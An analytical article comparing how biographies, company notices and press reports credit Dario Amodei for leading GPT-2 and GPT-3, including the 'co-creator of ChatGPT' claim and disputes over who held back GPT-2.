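Lessie AI, a website that compiles work histories, has what appears to be Amodei's own description of his job at OpenAI. In it he writes, "I led the efforts to build GPT-2 and GPT-3", with a link to the GPT-3 paper. He also describes himself as "one of two people" who set the overall research direction and wrote the annual research roadmap. He uses the present tense for that part, so he probably wrote it between May 2020, when the paper came out, and his departure that December. This is a second-hand copy, so the wording may not be exact. But the detail about two people matches OpenAI's notice, and he had no obvious reason to say he shared the role if he didn't.

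The profile and the notice also cover the same two points in the same order, and both contain the words "to build GPT-2 and GPT-3". Whoever drafted the notice may have worked from the profile. If so, OpenAI kept the reference to joint leadership of research and deliberately replaced "I led the efforts" with weaker wording. The resemblance could also be chance, since there aren't many ways to summarise the job in two lines.

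The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which lists Amodei in its advisory group, has an undated biography that follows the profile even more closely. It repeats the phrase "led the efforts to build GPT-2 and GPT-3" and has a similar passage about teams working on long-term safety, but it credits him with having "set the overall research direction at the organization" and mentions no partner. Someone probably rewrote the first-person text in the third person and left out Sutskever. The biography therefore suggests that Amodei alone decided what OpenAI would research, which contradicts OpenAI's notice and, apparently, his own earlier account.

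That biography doesn't mention Claude, so it probably dates from Anthropic's first years. The biographies that mention Claude, or that use the now standard sentence about GPT-2 and GPT-3, avoid the error because they leave out the research direction, but they make other large claims. Amodei's website calls him "the co-inventor" of reinforcement learning from human feedback, whereas the Stanford text said he led teams that studied how to build human preferences into AI. Business Roundtable says his "foundational research on scaling laws" revolutionised the industry.

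The claim about scaling laws is the more doubtful of the two, since Kaplan and McCandlish led that research at OpenAI. It is easier to defend if it refers to Amodei's earlier work at Baidu, which Big Technology counts as a contribution to the scaling laws, though he was one member of a team there too.

### Cautious wordings in the press

Journalists have mostly been more careful than the biographies. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Max Zahn wrote in ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026) that he "helped lead development" of the two models. Zahn attributes this to Anthropic's website but doesn't put it in quotation marks, so he may have chosen the cautious "helped" himself. For GPT-2, "helped" is more accurate than the biographies' wording because it leaves room for Radford, Sutskever and Daniela Amodei, but for GPT-3 it slightly understates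 Dario Amodei's role.

Five months earlier, Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) described Amodei as "one of the people responsible for the core technology that made ChatGPT possible". It did not use the word "led" or name either model. Hagey and Jin wrote in the Wall Street Journal that "he and his team" launched GPT-2 and GPT-3, which puts him at the head of a group without specifying what he did in it.

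The table compares these wordings with the standard claim that he "led the development" of both models.

| Source and date | Wording | Difference from the standard claim |
|---|---|---|
| Profile copied by Lessie AI, probably 2020 | "I led the efforts to build GPT-2 and GPT-3" | About the same on the models; adds that two people set OpenAI's research direction |
| OpenAI, December 2020 | "collaborating with the team to build GPT-2 and GPT-3" | Removes his leadership of the models; adds joint leadership of research with Sutskever |
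| Stanford Digital Economy Lab, undated | "led the efforts to build GPT-2 and GPT-3" | About the same on the models; adds the research direction, with no partner |
| Big Technology, 2025 | "entrusted Amodei with the leadership of the GPT-3 project" | The same for GPT-3; weaker for GPT-2, in which he "got directly involved" |
| Hagey and Jin, 2026 | "he and his team launched GPT-2 and GPT-3" | Adds the team; leaves his own part vague |
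| Reuters, June 2026 | "one of the people responsible for the core technology" | Removes "led"; adds a link to ChatGPT |
| ABC News, November 2026 | "helped lead development" | Allows for other leaders |

### "Co-creator of ChatGPT"

The World Economic Forum makes the largest claim, calling Amodei "co-creator of ChatGPT". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost two years after he left.

The Forum's page reads like two biographies joined end to end, because it mentions Amodei's Princeton doctorate, his post as Vice President and his work on human feedback twice each. The ChatGPT phrase is in the first half, while the second half matches the text on his website, which doesn't mention ChatGPT. Someone at the Forum may have added the phrase, so it would be unfair to treat it as Amodei's own claim.

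OpenAI developed ChatGPT from a successor to GPT-3, part of a line of models that Amodei had helped direct, and trained it with human feedback, a method he had helped develop. In Big Technology, Kantrowitz calls GPT-3 "the seeds of ChatGPT".

But a co-creator of a product is normally someone who worked on it, and by 2022 Amodei was running a competitor, Anthropic. Reuters, citing four people familiar with the matter, reports that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Altman immediately told employees to speed up a rival product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. If this is right, Amodei did affect when ChatGPT appeared, but as the head of a competing company.

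The phrase is also too broad. If work on GPT-3 makes someone a co-creator of ChatGPT, then the paper's other 30 authors are co-creators too, and the Google researchers who designed the transformer arguably are as well. The phrase gives no special credit to the people who turned the technology into a chatbot after Amodei left. Reuters's phrase about "core technology" describes the same connection without suggesting that he worked on the product.

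### The quarrel over recognition

Credit was already a source of tension at OpenAI before the GPT-3 paper came out, as Amodei's complaints about Altman and Altman's promise of equal publicity show. In the email making this promise, Altman also told the board that Amodei had agreed not to denigrate projects he didn't believe in but others wanted to pursue, according to Hagey and Jin. Kantrowitz also heard that Amodei sometimes disparaged such projects, and that some colleagues saw his long internal documents as "flag planting", a way of claiming territory.

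The slights that Hagey and Jin describe have little to do with language models. In 2018 Brockman asked Amodei to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei was angry to learn that the slide was for a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had told him about. He was also annoyed when Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast, because he had contributed more to it than Brockman had. These incidents show rivalry over status, but not that Altman or Brockman disagreed with him about who had led GPT-2 or GPT-3.

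Amodei got some public attention for GPT-3. Kantrowitz notes that he spoke enthusiastically about the model to the New York Times, after being relatively restrained about GPT-2. OpenAI evidently didn't hide him, but that doesn't settle whether Altman kept his promise.

Hagey and Jin's article contains no denial from OpenAI that Amodei led either model. Kantrowitz's profile credits him with leading GPT-3 and includes a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who defended the company's safety record and release decisions but didn't comment on who led GPT-3. The lack of a denial counts slightly in Amodei's favour, but it would count for more if the spokesperson had been answering a question about credit rather than criticism of the company.

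Both companies have reasons to prefer their own wording. Anthropic sells language models, so it helps if its chief executive has already led the development of famous ones. This mattered especially at the start, when the company had no products. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive and one of Anthropic's first investors, told Kantrowitz that at such an early stage "you fundamentally have to decide based on the people".

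The credit still matters now that anyone can buy Anthropic's shares. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, an entity controlled by the seven co-founders would have 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Investors are therefore relying heavily on the founders' judgement. Amodei's personal interest is also large. ABC News reported that, before trading began, each co-founder expected to keep a stake worth more than $17 billion.

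OpenAI has the opposite incentive, to present GPT-2 and GPT-3 as the work of the organisation rather than of a man who now runs its main rival. That incentive has probably grown since 2020, when OpenAI still looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with Amodei's new venture. Reuters reports that each company saw listing its shares first as a way to establish its chief executive as the leading voice in AI.

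These motives are a good reason to check both companies' wordings against the papers, but a compromise between the two wordings would be a mistake. OpenAI's weaker wording for GPT-3 conflicts with a statement its own researchers had signed, and Anthropic's interest in a strong claim doesn't make that statement less reliable.

### Who held back GPT-2

Some people exaggerate Amodei's role to blame him. In June 2026, people posting online held him solely responsible for OpenAI's February 2019 decision not to release the full version of GPT-2.

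Nothing in OpenAI's announcement at the time supports singling out Amodei. The company presented the decision as its own, and he was one of seven people who signed the post. He publicly backed the decision, but so did Radford and Wu, who had done most of the work on the model.

He probably didn't have the authority to make the decision alone either. Kantrowitz reports that Amodei didn't control releases. That remark follows his account of GPT-3 and isn't specifically about GPT-2, but Amodei held a lower post in February 2019 than during most of the work on GPT-3, so he is unlikely to have had more control over releases then.

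The posts are more plausible about what Amodei wanted. In early 2016, before he joined OpenAI, he argued with Brockman about how much to tell the public about AI. Hagey and Jin write that Amodei thought it might be unwise to broadcast the most optimistic views of AI's near future, and that the government should hear about sensitive matters first. Kantrowitz reports that some colleagues at OpenAI later thought him too concerned with keeping the technology's potential secret. He may well have argued for holding GPT-2 back, perhaps as strongly as anyone. But to be solely responsible, he would have had to impose that view on Altman and Sutskever, and he had needed a long fight just to keep Brockman off the language project.
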